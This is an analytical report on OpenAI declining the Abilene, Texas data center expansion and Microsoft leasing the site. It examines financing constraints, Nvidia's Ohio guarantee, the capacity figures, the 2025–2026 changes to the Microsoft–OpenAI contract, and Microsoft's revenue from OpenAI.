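An immediate shortage of cash is a poor explanation for OpenAI's decision to turn down the Abilene expansion. In late March, OpenAI announced that it had raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, enough to cover more than two years of computing at the 2026 level (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI is 'strongly positioned,' says Wedbush's Dan Ives*). OpenAI had turned down the expansion before this announcement, but Amazon had promised it up to $50 billion in February. On March 10, Oracle wrote that some of the largest buyers of AI computing, a group that very likely included OpenAI, had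 recently strengthened their finances "quite substantially".

It is more plausible that OpenAI worried about paying for computing in later years. In April the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed its goal of 1 billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, and had about 900 million in February. It had also missed several monthly revenue targets early in 2026. According to the same report, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had warned colleagues that the company might have trouble paying for future computing contracts. Friar and Sam Altman called the claims "ridiculous" in a statement to Reuters.

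Shares in Oracle, CoreWeave, Nvidia and AMD fell after the report. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush Securities, told Estrada that the fall was "an overreaction" and that Wedbush would be buying Oracle shares. Wedbush's analysts saw very strong demand for OpenAI's products and strongly disagreed that OpenAI's growth was weakening.

Their reply is mostly about demand, whereas the warning attributed to Friar was about paying for computers. OpenAI could have been growing fast and still struggled to pay for these contracts, because it committed to them years before the revenue arrived. If Friar did give that warning, it would help explain why OpenAI might turn down another $40 billion of spending. But OpenAI added $100 billion to its Amazon contract at around the same time, although Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have made that contract easier to afford than anything Oracle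 could offer.

### What lenders would accept

Banks normally limit how much they lend against the credit of any one company. None has published its limit for Oracle or OpenAI, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Abilene expansion would have exceeded it.

Lenders had already provided about $66 billion: the loans for the original campus, $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin, and $18 billion for New Mexico. Repayment of all of it depends largely on Oracle paying for data centers that it needs mainly for OpenAI. Although the buildings are in different states, many of the loans could go bad together if OpenAI stopped paying. A bank could consider the Abilene expansion a sound project and still refuse to lend for it because it had too many loans of the same kind.

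Peck reports that about 20 banks provided the New Mexico money, an average of $900 million each. Banks often share large loans, so this does not prove that any of them had reached a limit. The Wall Street Journal report cited in Zitron's newsletter is more relevant, because it described lenders as uncomfortable with funding more capacity for Oracle.

Lenders showed clearer signs of reluctance later in the year. They reportedly cut a loan to SoftBank secured on its OpenAI shares from $10 billion to $6 billion because they found the shares hard to value, according to 董's Chinese article on the S&P downgrade, *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. By November the New Mexico loan had traded at 90 cents on the dollar, Dubitsky writes. A bank that sells its share at that price to make room for new lending loses a tenth of what it lent. But New Mexico had its own troubles, including a state official's rejection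 of part of the plans that summer, and the SoftBank loan relied on shares instead of rent, so neither case shows what banks would have said about Abilene in February.

### What the reports leave open

Tom's Hardware reported that financing negotiations "failed" but did not name the company that ended them. Crusoe's lenders may have wanted a higher interest rate, or more equity from Crusoe and its investors. Crusoe may have asked for more rent than Oracle would pay. Oracle may have wanted OpenAI to pay in advance, or OpenAI may have found the price too high even without paying in advance. The published reports are consistent with any of these.

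If The Information is right that Oracle kept trying to take the buildings after OpenAI declined, then no lender had yet made it impossible for Oracle to proceed. Oracle would otherwise have had little reason to continue.

Oracle's credit is still more likely to have been the obstacle than OpenAI's cash or a general shortage of bank money. Oracle would have needed the largest sum, it was already asking customers to pay for chips, and the report of uncomfortable lenders was about Oracle. Its credit probably made the project more expensive, but that doesn't mean nobody would fund it.

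### Microsoft as a test

Microsoft agreed to rent the site less than three weeks after Bloomberg reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped it. The land and the developer stayed the same, so neither could have made financing impossible. But Microsoft had much stronger credit. Quirke notes that it has an AAA rating, the highest S&P gives.

One would expect this if Oracle's credit had been the problem. A bank can lend to Crusoe at a lower rate when Microsoft owes the rent. On a $6 billion loan, for example, each percentage point of interest costs $60 million a year, which Crusoe has to recover through the rent or take out of its profit. Microsoft could also buy the chips without adding to Oracle's debt.

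But Microsoft could also have ended up with the lease because OpenAI wanted a different site. Companies with good credit also turn down buildings they don't need. Crusoe has not published Microsoft's rent or the terms of any loan for the new buildings, so outsiders cannot check whether Microsoft got a better deal than Oracle was offered.

The two explanations could also both be true. If Oracle's borrowing costs pushed up the price of computing in Abilene, OpenAI might have chosen a cheaper site for that reason. Sachin Katti's statement that OpenAI put the capacity elsewhere and Bloomberg's report about financing would then both be accurate.

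A better test of the credit explanation would be a company with weak credit that tried to get the site. Oracle may have been such a company in the weeks after OpenAI declined, when Oracle reportedly had another customer in mind. Its failure to take the buildings gives the explanation some support, but this account relies on one unnamed person, and the other customer may have lost interest first.

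### Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio

OpenAI's August lease of about 8 GW in Ohio is the clearest evidence that its own promise to pay was not enough for a project of that size. Nvidia is providing a backstop for the first 4.25 GW and might extend it to the entire campus, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Deutscher. Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover the losses of SB Energy, the owner, if OpenAI abandons the lease and SB Energy cannot find another tenant. If SB Energy has to sell, Nvidia would pay any shortfall in the site's value, up to $105 billion.

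Suppose that the agreed value was $120 billion and SB Energy could sell the site for only $50 billion. Nvidia would pay the $70 billion difference. If the site sold for $10 billion, Nvidia would pay the full $105 billion, and SB Energy and its lenders would lose the other $5 billion. This hypothetical example shows why a bank deciding whether to lend would care much more about Nvidia's finances than OpenAI's.

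The $105 billion guarantee is large compared with the cost of the buildings. It works out to about $13 billion per gigawatt if spread over 8 GW, or about $25 billion per gigawatt over the first 4.25 GW. The buildings and other non-computing costs at Abilene were $12 billion to $18 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia may therefore be taking on much of the risk that a landlord and its lenders would normally carry.

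OpenAI's need for a guarantor means that lenders wanted protection in case it failed, or would have charged much more without that protection. It does not mean that OpenAI cannot pay its rent. OpenAI has a short record of revenue, large commitments and no public share price, so even a lender that expected it to do well might not want to depend on it for the 20 years of the lease.

Nvidia has a strong reason to help, since the campus is due to hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its chips. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. But if OpenAI left and nobody else wanted a huge AI data center, Nvidia would have to pay SB Energy under the guarantee, probably at a time when demand for its chips was low too.

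The guarantee also makes the lease somewhat weaker evidence of OpenAI's demand. A landlord without such protection would have examined closely whether OpenAI could use and pay for 8 GW. SB Energy has less reason to do so because Nvidia would cover much of the loss, and Nvidia's hope of selling chips affects its judgment. OpenAI may sincerely intend to use the site, but the size of the lease partly reflects what Nvidia was willing to guarantee.

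In Abilene, Oracle's lease similarly gave Crusoe's lenders a financially stronger company to rely on than OpenAI. The Ohio deal therefore fits the view that OpenAI's growth depends on finding companies willing to back it with their own credit, and that Oracle could not do this indefinitely.

It also gives reason to doubt that money alone ended the Abilene expansion. A guarantee proportional to the one in Ohio would have been $8 billion to $15 billion for 600 MW, far less than Nvidia later offered. Nvidia had already reportedly paid Crusoe a deposit for the site, but it approached Meta as a tenant. Nvidia may not yet have been ready to guarantee OpenAI's leases in March. If it was, its search for another tenant suggests that OpenAI no longer wanted the site, even with help to pay for it.

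## Why did Microsoft take the site?

Microsoft was short of computing capacity for its customers, and Abilene offered a large amount of it in 2027. Crusoe found its new tenant quickly, which is good evidence that big technology companies wanted sites like this one. OpenAI could have had its own reasons to decline a site that others wanted, so the speed of the deal is weak evidence about OpenAI.

### Meta's talks and Nvidia's deposit

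Crusoe was already talking to Meta when the public learned that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped out. Nvidia had reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and was trying to bring in Meta as a tenant to keep AMD's chips out. Meta declined to comment, and Nvidia did not respond, according to Bloomberg's March 6 story as republished by Insurance Journal (2026).

Nvidia had reason to worry about AMD. Meta had agreed in February to install 6 GW of AMD equipment, and Crusoe was doing business with AMD too. *AMD Mirrors Nvidia Strategy With $300M Crusoe Backstop Deal* (Suresh, 2026) relayed a report on March 5 that AMD would guarantee a loan of up to $300 million to Crusoe. AMD chips would secure the loan, and AMD would rent the chips from Crusoe if Crusoe could not find enough customers for them.

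Nvidia's deposit was less than 1% of the sale it was meant to protect, since chips for another 600 MW would cost $16 billion to $29 billion at the original campus's prices. Nvidia reportedly wanted to influence whose chips went into the buildings, which suggests that it expected somebody to fill them. The deposit is therefore not a clear sign that tenants were scarce, even though Nvidia was paying to help find one.

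The reports do not explain why Meta didn't take the site. That month, Meta raised its planned spending elsewhere in West Texas, to more than $10 billion for a 1 GW campus in El Paso, according to CoStar News' *Microsoft joins tech giant rivals betting on West Texas*. Nvidia probably still got what it wanted from Microsoft, since Epoch AI expects Microsoft to install Nvidia's Rubin chips, although Crusoe's announcement doesn't name a chip supplier.

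### How long the site was available

Bloomberg reported the agreement on March 24, only 18 days after its first story, and Crusoe announced Microsoft as its tenant on March 27.

The search probably took longer than that, since OpenAI had reportedly declined the expansion several weeks before the first story. Microsoft was in advanced talks by March 11. Talks on such a large project are unlikely to have got that far in five days, so Microsoft and Crusoe had probably been in contact before the news came out. Crusoe may have had a month or more to look for a tenant.

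### What Microsoft gets

Crusoe is constructing two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, more than three times the 103 MW of each building on the original campus. It is also building a 900 MW power plant with batteries on the site.

CoStar News reported that the plant would add 900 MW to the grid, but Crusoe describes it as "behind-the-meter", meaning it supplies the site directly. The plant is over two and a half times the size of the 350 MW backup plant that O'Brien reported at the original campus. If Microsoft's site uses the typical 60–80% of its capacity on average, it will consume 540 to 720 MW. The plant could therefore run the site without the grid most of the time, even with some generators down for maintenance.

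Crusoe expects to turn on power to the first building in mid-2027. Based on forecasts in a regulatory filing, Epoch AI estimates that computers will be working in the first building on September 17 and in the second on November 11. Similar forecasts for buildings 3 and 4 of the original campus were two to three months too early. A delay of that length here would push Microsoft's second building into early 2028.

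Crusoe is also behind schedule on the original Abilene campus. In the same announcement, it said it would complete the campus at the end of 2026, about half a year after the earlier public target.

There is little evidence of how construction for Microsoft is going. In March, Crusoe said land clearing and site preparation were underway. Epoch AI's entry for the site, last updated on July 25, lists it as under construction with no computers running, but its newest satellite image is from January 16, before Microsoft signed. So the 2027 dates are still forecasts that no one has checked against visible progress.

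### Reconciling 600, 700, 800 and 900 MW

Press reports gave at least four sizes for the expansion. They describe two different plans, each measured in two ways.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it most likely measures |
|---|---|---|
| 600 MW | OpenAI's "potential expansion" of September 2025 | IT power of the plan that OpenAI dropped |
| 700 MW | Bloomberg's report of March 24 | IT power of Microsoft's site (672 MW), rounded |
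| 800 MW | The gap between 1.2 GW and "about 2.0 gigawatts" in Bloomberg's March 6 story | Facility power of the plan that OpenAI dropped |
| 900 MW | Crusoe's announcement | Facility power of Microsoft's site, and the capacity of its power plant |

The 600 MW figure is the least certain because OpenAI did not specify whether it meant IT power or facility power. If it meant IT power, the corresponding facility power would be 804 MW, using the ratio of 1.34 at Microsoft's site. That matches the growth from 1.2 GW to about 2.0 GW that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had been discussing since mid-2025, according to Bloomberg. The 600 MW would also be close to the 618 MW of IT power in six more buildings of the original design, which OpenAI may have turned down.

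Bloomberg's sources may have loosely rounded a total that was really 1.8 GW, in which case OpenAI's 600 MW was facility power. But if the table is right, Microsoft took about 12% more than OpenAI would have, on either measure.

Microsoft's 900 MW and the original 1.2 GW add up to the 2.1 GW that Crusoe advertises for all ten buildings. That figure is power for the whole facility, although O'Brien calls it "computing capacity". The computers would get about 1.5 GW of it.

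### Microsoft's shortage of capacity

Microsoft leased the Abilene site as part of a much larger expansion, and it would probably have been looking for sites whatever OpenAI did. *Microsoft agrees to rent a 700-megawatt Texas data center* (Drecksler, 2026) reported that Microsoft had paused many data center projects in 2025 but then signed about $50 billion of leases in its most recent quarter. The last quarter for which Microsoft had reported results ended in December, so that amount probably did not include the Abilene lease.

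Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said on a podcast that he expected the building boom to produce too much computing capacity by 2027 or 2028 and looked forward to renting it cheaply, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. The timing of the Abilene deal is therefore odd, because Microsoft agreed in early 2026, before the surplus he expected, to rent a site that opens in 2027.

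Nadella may have become less confident about a glut, or Microsoft may have needed the capacity too much to wait for one. Even a glut of computers might not make sites with power cheap. Colliers, a property company, estimated that power shortages, permit delays and supply bottlenecks had held up or stopped about $64 billion of US projects since 2023, according to CoStar News. In Abilene, Crusoe had already started clearing the land and planned to build its own power plant.

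Microsoft explained its decision briefly in Crusoe's announcement, where its executive Noelle Walsh cited growing customer demand for AI and the need for reliable infrastructure at scale. In June, Walsh gave similar reasons in Microsoft's *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) for a campus of about 2 GW in Pecos, which is also in West Texas and has its own gas plant. That project will take five to seven years, and Microsoft wrote that it can adjust the capacity as demand changes.

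Microsoft's purchases are more convincing evidence of strong demand than its statements, since a company that sells cloud services has an incentive to say that demand is strong. That same month, Microsoft turned to Amazon, its main competitor in cloud computing, for extra capacity for its code-hosting service GitHub, as Hale (2026) reported in *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*. GitHub may mostly need ordinary servers, which a site full of AI chips would not provide, but Microsoft would be unlikely to pay a competitor if it had plenty of capacity of its own.

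The shortage continued into the fall. Revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, rose 48% to $33.2 billion in the quarter ending in September, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations* (Bishop, 2026). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, told investors that demand still exceeded supply, according to *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (格隆汇, 2026), a Chinese report on the results.

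Microsoft's capital spending that quarter was $45.2 billion, below its forecast of more than $50 billion. Hood attributed the shortfall to outside providers delivering computing capacity late. Microsoft also lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because of these delays, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by Business Insider.

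All of this came after the lease, so it cannot show what Microsoft knew in March. But it is more consistent with the $50 billion of earlier leases than with the idea that Microsoft took Abilene only because it was a bargain.

### The end of the Oracle rental

In November, Microsoft seemed to be cutting back on rented computing power. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Winding Down Oracle Deal to Rent AI Cloud Capacity* (2026) reported that Microsoft had declined to renew a contract with Oracle and had been turning off the rented computers for months. People familiar with the matter said the computers used older Nvidia chips and no longer fit Microsoft's specifications. Oracle's shares fell nearly 3% that day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* (2026).

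The contract dated from 2023, when Microsoft needed computing power for an AI version of its search engine, Bing. The contract's value and size are not public, so it may have been small compared with the 672 MW in Abilene.

Ending the Oracle contract does not mean that Microsoft needed less computing power overall. Under that contract, Microsoft rented finished computers and could not choose newer chips for them. In Abilene it leases buildings, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft to own the chips inside.

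Microsoft was also becoming less willing to rely on other companies' computers. It had committed more than $80 billion to outside cloud providers such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius, but some of its managers were unhappy with high costs and late delivery, according to *消息称微软不再续签甲骨文 AI 算力租赁协议* (2026), DoNews' Chinese summary of the Bloomberg story. Blanco (2026), in *Microsoft recorta neoclouds*, relayed a CNBC report that Microsoft was cutting its list of these providers to a few important ones while building more capacity itself.

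Microsoft canceled a UK project with Nscale in October, according to Wheatley's *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk* (2026). By November 5 it had left three Nscale projects, according to 格隆汇's *微软已退出三个Nscale项目* (2026). EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026) lists IREN, Nebius and Nscale as the companies whose projects Microsoft was reviewing. Crusoe is not among them, but Microsoft's impatience with late projects could become a problem for Crusoe if the Abilene buildings are delayed.

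Oracle replied that demand for its older chips remained strong, and that it was renewing contracts for four-year-old chips at prices 20% above the original deals. If that is right, Microsoft gave up computers during its own shortage because they no longer suited it, even though other customers would pay more for them. OpenAI could have turned down Abilene in the same way while wanting more computing power overall.

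### What the quick re-letting proves

Meta, Microsoft and probably the other customer Oracle had in mind all thought they could use hundreds of megawatts in 2027. This is strong evidence against the idea that Abilene became available because demand for AI computing was falling across the industry.

Not every site would have found a tenant so quickly. In June, Crusoe said it had "paused" a planned data center in Wyoming after failing to win customers including Google (Collins, 2026, *Crusoe said it had “paused” a plan*). Google later bought the site, as Crusoe announced in *Google Acquires Crusoe’s Wyoming Data Center Site*. The land was evidently worth having, but Crusoe could not find a tenant on its original terms. Abilene was easier to lease because it had a working campus next door and help from Nvidia.

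Microsoft's lease is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was cutting its plans or moving 600 MW to another campus, because Microsoft would have had the same reasons to take the site in either case. The lease does make it less likely that OpenAI turned down the site because of a defect that would have put off any tenant, such as unreliable power or cooling that Crusoe could not fix.

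## What did the lease show about the relationship between OpenAI and Microsoft?

The lease showed very little about the companies' relationship. Microsoft had stopped being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power in January 2025, more than a year before it leased the site, and it gave up its exclusive right to resell OpenAI's models a month after the lease. But OpenAI was becoming a much larger customer. It brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue from July to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total.

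### Neighbors in Abilene

The idea that the lease marked a separation comes mainly from O'Brien's Associated Press story of March 27. O'Brien wrote that the deal would make the two companies "neighbors", and that they were increasingly developing AI separately even on the same tract of land. O'Brien also noted that Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and still held about 27% of the company.

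Fortune's headline for the story called the deal a telling sign of how far the companies had drifted apart. Elsewhere the story ran under the Associated Press headline *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion after OpenAI backs away* (2026), which makes no claim about the relationship. Nobody quoted in the article discusses the relationship either, so Fortune's headline depends on O'Brien's short description of the background.

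OpenAI and Microsoft need very little contact as neighbors in Abilene. Their sites have separate buildings, power plants and contracts. They share a developer, but that does not require them to deal with each other.

OpenAI could end up using Microsoft's buildings at Abilene, although Microsoft has not named the customers it will serve there. OpenAI buys a lot of computing power from Azure, and a cloud company can run a customer's work in any data center with suitable chips. Microsoft said it wanted the site because of growing customer demand for AI, and OpenAI is probably its largest AI customer. But O'Brien mentions no shared equipment and doesn't suggest that OpenAI will use the buildings, and Crusoe's announcement of the lease doesn't mention OpenAI.

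The original campus is better evidence than the expansion site of how the relationship changed. Raffetto reported that Oracle first planned to supply OpenAI at the original campus through Microsoft. Oracle dropped that plan, so Microsoft lost its role as intermediary at a site that OpenAI still uses. At the expansion site, OpenAI turned down buildings that Oracle would have rented, and no one has reported that Microsoft was part of that plan.

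### How Microsoft's exclusive supply ended

Microsoft had two kinds of exclusive rights, one covering where OpenAI bought its computing power and the other covering which cloud companies could sell OpenAI's models. A decision about a data center in Texas can only be evidence about the first kind.

The partnership began in 2019, and for years OpenAI had to get its computing power from Microsoft. On January 21, 2025, the day OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft said it had replaced its exclusive right to provide new capacity with a right of first refusal. OpenAI could then use another supplier for new capacity, but only after giving Microsoft the chance to provide it.

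Microsoft kept even its right of first refusal for only nine months. Its *Current Report on Form 8-K* (2025) dates the next agreement to October 28, 2025, when OpenAI was also reorganizing its ownership. Microsoft gave up the right and OpenAI agreed to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to a copy of the terms on the website invest24. After the reorganization, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, counting securities that can be converted into shares. Microsoft had promised OpenAI $13 billion in funding and had paid $11.7 billion of it by the end of 2025, according to a summary of Microsoft's accounts by Game Industry Library (2026).

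By March 2026, Microsoft had no special right over where OpenAI got its computing power. OpenAI didn't need Microsoft's permission to expand in Abilene with Oracle, and it didn't break any agreement with Microsoft by deciding not to.

The looser terms may have suited Microsoft too. The day after the companies announced the October agreement, Satya Nadella told analysts that Microsoft was willing to turn down business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. He said that if all the demand came for one kind of service, it was "not a long-term business we want to be in", and that he felt better the day after each refusal. The quoted remarks don't name OpenAI, but few other customers could have caused Microsoft this worry. If he did mean OpenAI, Microsoft was choosing to leave some of OpenAI's demand to Oracle and others.

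The October agreement also allowed the companies to develop AI separately. Microsoft could now pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to keep its models under limits on computing power that were far above what the leading models needed at the time. OpenAI could develop products with other companies. O'Brien accurately described the two companies as working more independently, but the contract had allowed this for five months before the lease.

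### The amendment of April 27, 2026

A month after Crusoe announced the lease, Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement again. OpenAI (2026) listed the new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*. The table compares them with the earlier ones.

| | Before | After April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Some only on Azure, others on any cloud | All on any cloud, but first on Azure |
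| Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verified AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | A share of sales of the OpenAI products it resold | None |
| OpenAI's commitment to buy Azure services | An additional $250 billion | No change announced |

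OpenAI could previously offer some products only on Azure, including those it developed with other companies and sold through an API, which lets a customer's software use OpenAI's models. This restriction mattered to Amazon and Google, whose cloud customers might want OpenAI's models without moving to Azure. Both companies can now offer those models, though Microsoft should normally get each product first.

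The rule about Azure coming first doesn't apply if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. The wording is odd, because a company that cannot do something has no choice to make. It may mean that Microsoft can keep its priority by agreeing to add whatever is missing, but OpenAI didn't explain it in its announcement.

The change to the license hurts Microsoft less than it may seem, because Microsoft can keep using OpenAI's models in its own products, such as its Copilot assistants, for another six years. However, it can no longer stop OpenAI from licensing the same technology to a competitor.

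OpenAI's payments to Microsoft became more predictable. Under the October terms, they would have stopped whenever a panel of experts verified that AGI had arrived. They now continue through 2030 whatever OpenAI achieves. In return, Microsoft accepted a limit on the total, which OpenAI didn't disclose, and gave up any chance of payments after 2030. This trade would have appealed to Microsoft much more if it expected AGI soon than if it expected AGI to take decades.

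Microsoft had been paying OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling OpenAI's products, and can now keep all of it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents this as what Microsoft got for giving up exclusivity.

Microsoft describes the same events very differently. It wrote in its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), that it had "extended" the partnership in October 2025 and April 2026. That is fair for October, when OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of services, but generous for April, since OpenAI's announcement mentions no new purchase or investment. Microsoft has a good reason to reassure its shareholders. However, "breaks free" is also an exaggeration, because OpenAI still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue and must normally launch its products on Azure first.

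None of the April terms concerns a particular data center. OpenAI wrote that the companies were still working together on "gigawatts of new datacenter capacity", but named no sites.

### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

If the companies were separating financially, Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI should have stopped growing or begun to fall. It rose quickly instead.

| Period | Revenue from OpenAI | Microsoft's total revenue | OpenAI's share |
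|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | At most $8.3 billion | $82.9 billion | At most 10% |
| July 2025–June 2026 | $24.1 billion | $331.8 billion | 7.3% |
| July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $92.3 billion | 10.8% |

The upper limit in the first row is calculated from Microsoft's notes to its financial statements for the quarter in which it leased the Abilene site, where the company reported that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its revenue. The limit holds only if Microsoft counts OpenAI's revenue-share payments as sales to a customer.

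The $10 billion figure comes from *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), and Microsoft's total revenue for that quarter comes from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Microsoft made about two thirds more from OpenAI than in an average quarter of the previous year. Bishop points out that this was more than Microsoft made from Xbox, from search and advertising, or from Windows licenses and Surface devices. These are the latest figures, because Microsoft has not yet reported on the quarter that ends in December.

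The annual figure of $24.1 billion covers both Azure services and OpenAI's revenue-share payments, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*, a Polish article on the annual report. 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) notes that it is unclear what the quarterly figure includes.

The missing breakdown matters for judging how closely the companies work together. Azure revenue depends on how much computing power OpenAI gets from Microsoft, while the revenue share depends on OpenAI's sales and can grow even when OpenAI uses another supplier. For example, if OpenAI sells more ChatGPT subscriptions and runs the extra work on Oracle's computers in Abilene, Microsoft can collect more from OpenAI without supplying any more computing power. Some of the growth in 2026 may have happened this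 way.

The figures are also revenue, not profit. Microsoft has not disclosed how much it keeps after paying for chips, buildings and electricity, as Prior points out in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (2026). In the part of Microsoft that includes Azure, the cost of providing services rose 44% in the year to June, while revenue rose 30%.

Microsoft also benefits from OpenAI in ways not included in these revenue figures. Its investments in OpenAI added $6.5 billion to its pre-tax income that year, mostly because of a one-time accounting gain from the October reorganization. It also sells other customers products that use OpenAI's models, such as Copilot.

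CentrumXP values Microsoft's 27% stake at $135 billion, which implies that all of OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation that OpenAI announced in March, 27% would be worth about $230 billion, though OpenAI may have reduced Microsoft's share by selling new shares. As a large shareholder, Microsoft can gain when OpenAI finds cheap computing power elsewhere, so a deal between OpenAI and Oracle isn't simply a loss for Microsoft.

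### A growing dependence on older contracts

Microsoft has also become more exposed to the risk that OpenAI cannot pay. OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, about three months of revenue at that year's average rate, and had yet to make most of the $250 billion in Azure purchases.

On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) put its commercial backlog at $678 billion, up 84% from a year earlier but only 25% without OpenAI. Those percentages imply that OpenAI accounts for at least $215 billion of the backlog, or nearly a third. Growth of 84% means the year-earlier total was about $368 billion. Even if none of that was OpenAI's, 25% growth would bring the non-OpenAI backlog to only about $461 billion, with OpenAI accounting for the rest of the current total.

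Oracle is more exposed than Microsoft, since S&P estimates that about half of Oracle's backlog comes from OpenAI. Still, a third of the backlog is a lot for one customer at a company of Microsoft's size.

On the same call, Amy Hood told investors that nearly 90% of Microsoft's cloud revenue came from customers other than "frontier model companies", the developers of the most advanced AI models. Microsoft would clearly survive the loss of OpenAI, but its AI business depends much more on that customer. Corden (2026) reported an analysis that put OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. This seems plausible, because in April Microsoft (2026) put its AI revenue at $37 billion a year, based on its most recent sales, and OpenAI's payments of $24.1 billion are 65% of that. The two figures cover different periods, and Microsoft may not count all of OpenAI's payments as AI revenue,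 so the true share could be well above or below 70%.

Rising revenue is better evidence of financial dependence than of a close relationship, because it mostly follows from earlier contracts. OpenAI committed to the $250 billion in October 2025. Even if the companies had started no new projects together after that, OpenAI would still have had to buy those services, and Microsoft's revenue could have grown just as it did. At $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI would need more than six years to use up the commitment, even if all of that money went to Azure.

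New orders are a better test, and they were weaker. From April to June, the value of new commercial contracts rose 18% from a year earlier excluding OpenAI but only 10% including it, so OpenAI was apparently committing less than it had the year before. Hood also said that all the growth in the backlog since March had come from customers other than frontier model companies. By the end of September the backlog was $677 billion, almost the same as in June. OpenAI had just ordered $250 billion of services and had little need to order more, so these figures don't mean that it was leaving. But it was making its large new commitments to other suppliers, including Amazon.

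### Where the companies do compete

Microsoft's own products are better evidence of separation from OpenAI than the lease is. In July Nadella said Microsoft had announced more than a dozen new models, including its first reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. He said one of its coding models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel at a much lower cost. Microsoft was also designing its software so that "every model is substitutable". Being able to replace OpenAI's models easily would put Microsoft in a better position to negotiate with OpenAI, or to leave it.

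Microsoft had other partners too. It reported a $3.2 billion gain that quarter on its investment in Anthropic, and it offers Anthropic's models to its customers alongside OpenAI's.

But the companies were still connecting their technology. Nadella said that Maia 200, an AI chip Microsoft designed, was running OpenAI's models, and that OpenAI was also using Microsoft's Cobalt processors. ChatGPT used a Microsoft service that gives AI systems information from the web. Microsoft seems to want to sell as much as it can to OpenAI without depending on it.

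### How much the lease adds

Outsiders can learn almost nothing about the relationship from the lease, because Microsoft would probably have leased the site whether the relationship was good or bad. Microsoft was short of capacity for its customers, and OpenAI's Azure commitment made the shortage worse. It would have needed more data centers to serve OpenAI if the two companies were as close as ever, or for its own models and other customers if it was drifting away from OpenAI.

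The site was also a small part of the capacity Microsoft was adding. From April to June alone, Microsoft put about a gigawatt into use, roughly as much as the whole Abilene lease will provide. At the end of March, it had $196.6 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centers. The Abilene lease attracted attention because of who had turned the site down and what was next door.

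No one has reported that Microsoft and OpenAI bid against each other for the site, or that OpenAI asked Microsoft for capacity there and couldn't get it. Either could have been evidence of a split. OpenAI had reportedly already declined the expansion, so if Microsoft was competing with anyone for the site, it was with Meta and the other customer Oracle had in mind.

There is also no sign that the lease led to the April amendment. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Abilene, and Bloomberg explained the amendment as an exchange of exclusivity for money. The companies renegotiated their licenses, their payments and the rules for selling OpenAI's products, none of which depended on who rented the two Abilene buildings. Judging by the timing and Amazon's interests, OpenAI's February contract with Amazon is a more likely influence, because a cloud company that invests in OpenAI would want to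 sell its models.

If Microsoft had kept its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with computing power, Oracle would have needed Microsoft's agreement to offer OpenAI the extra buildings. The end of that exclusivity therefore helps explain how OpenAI came to have an expansion plan with Oracle, but not why OpenAI gave up the plan or why Microsoft, rather than another company, took the site.
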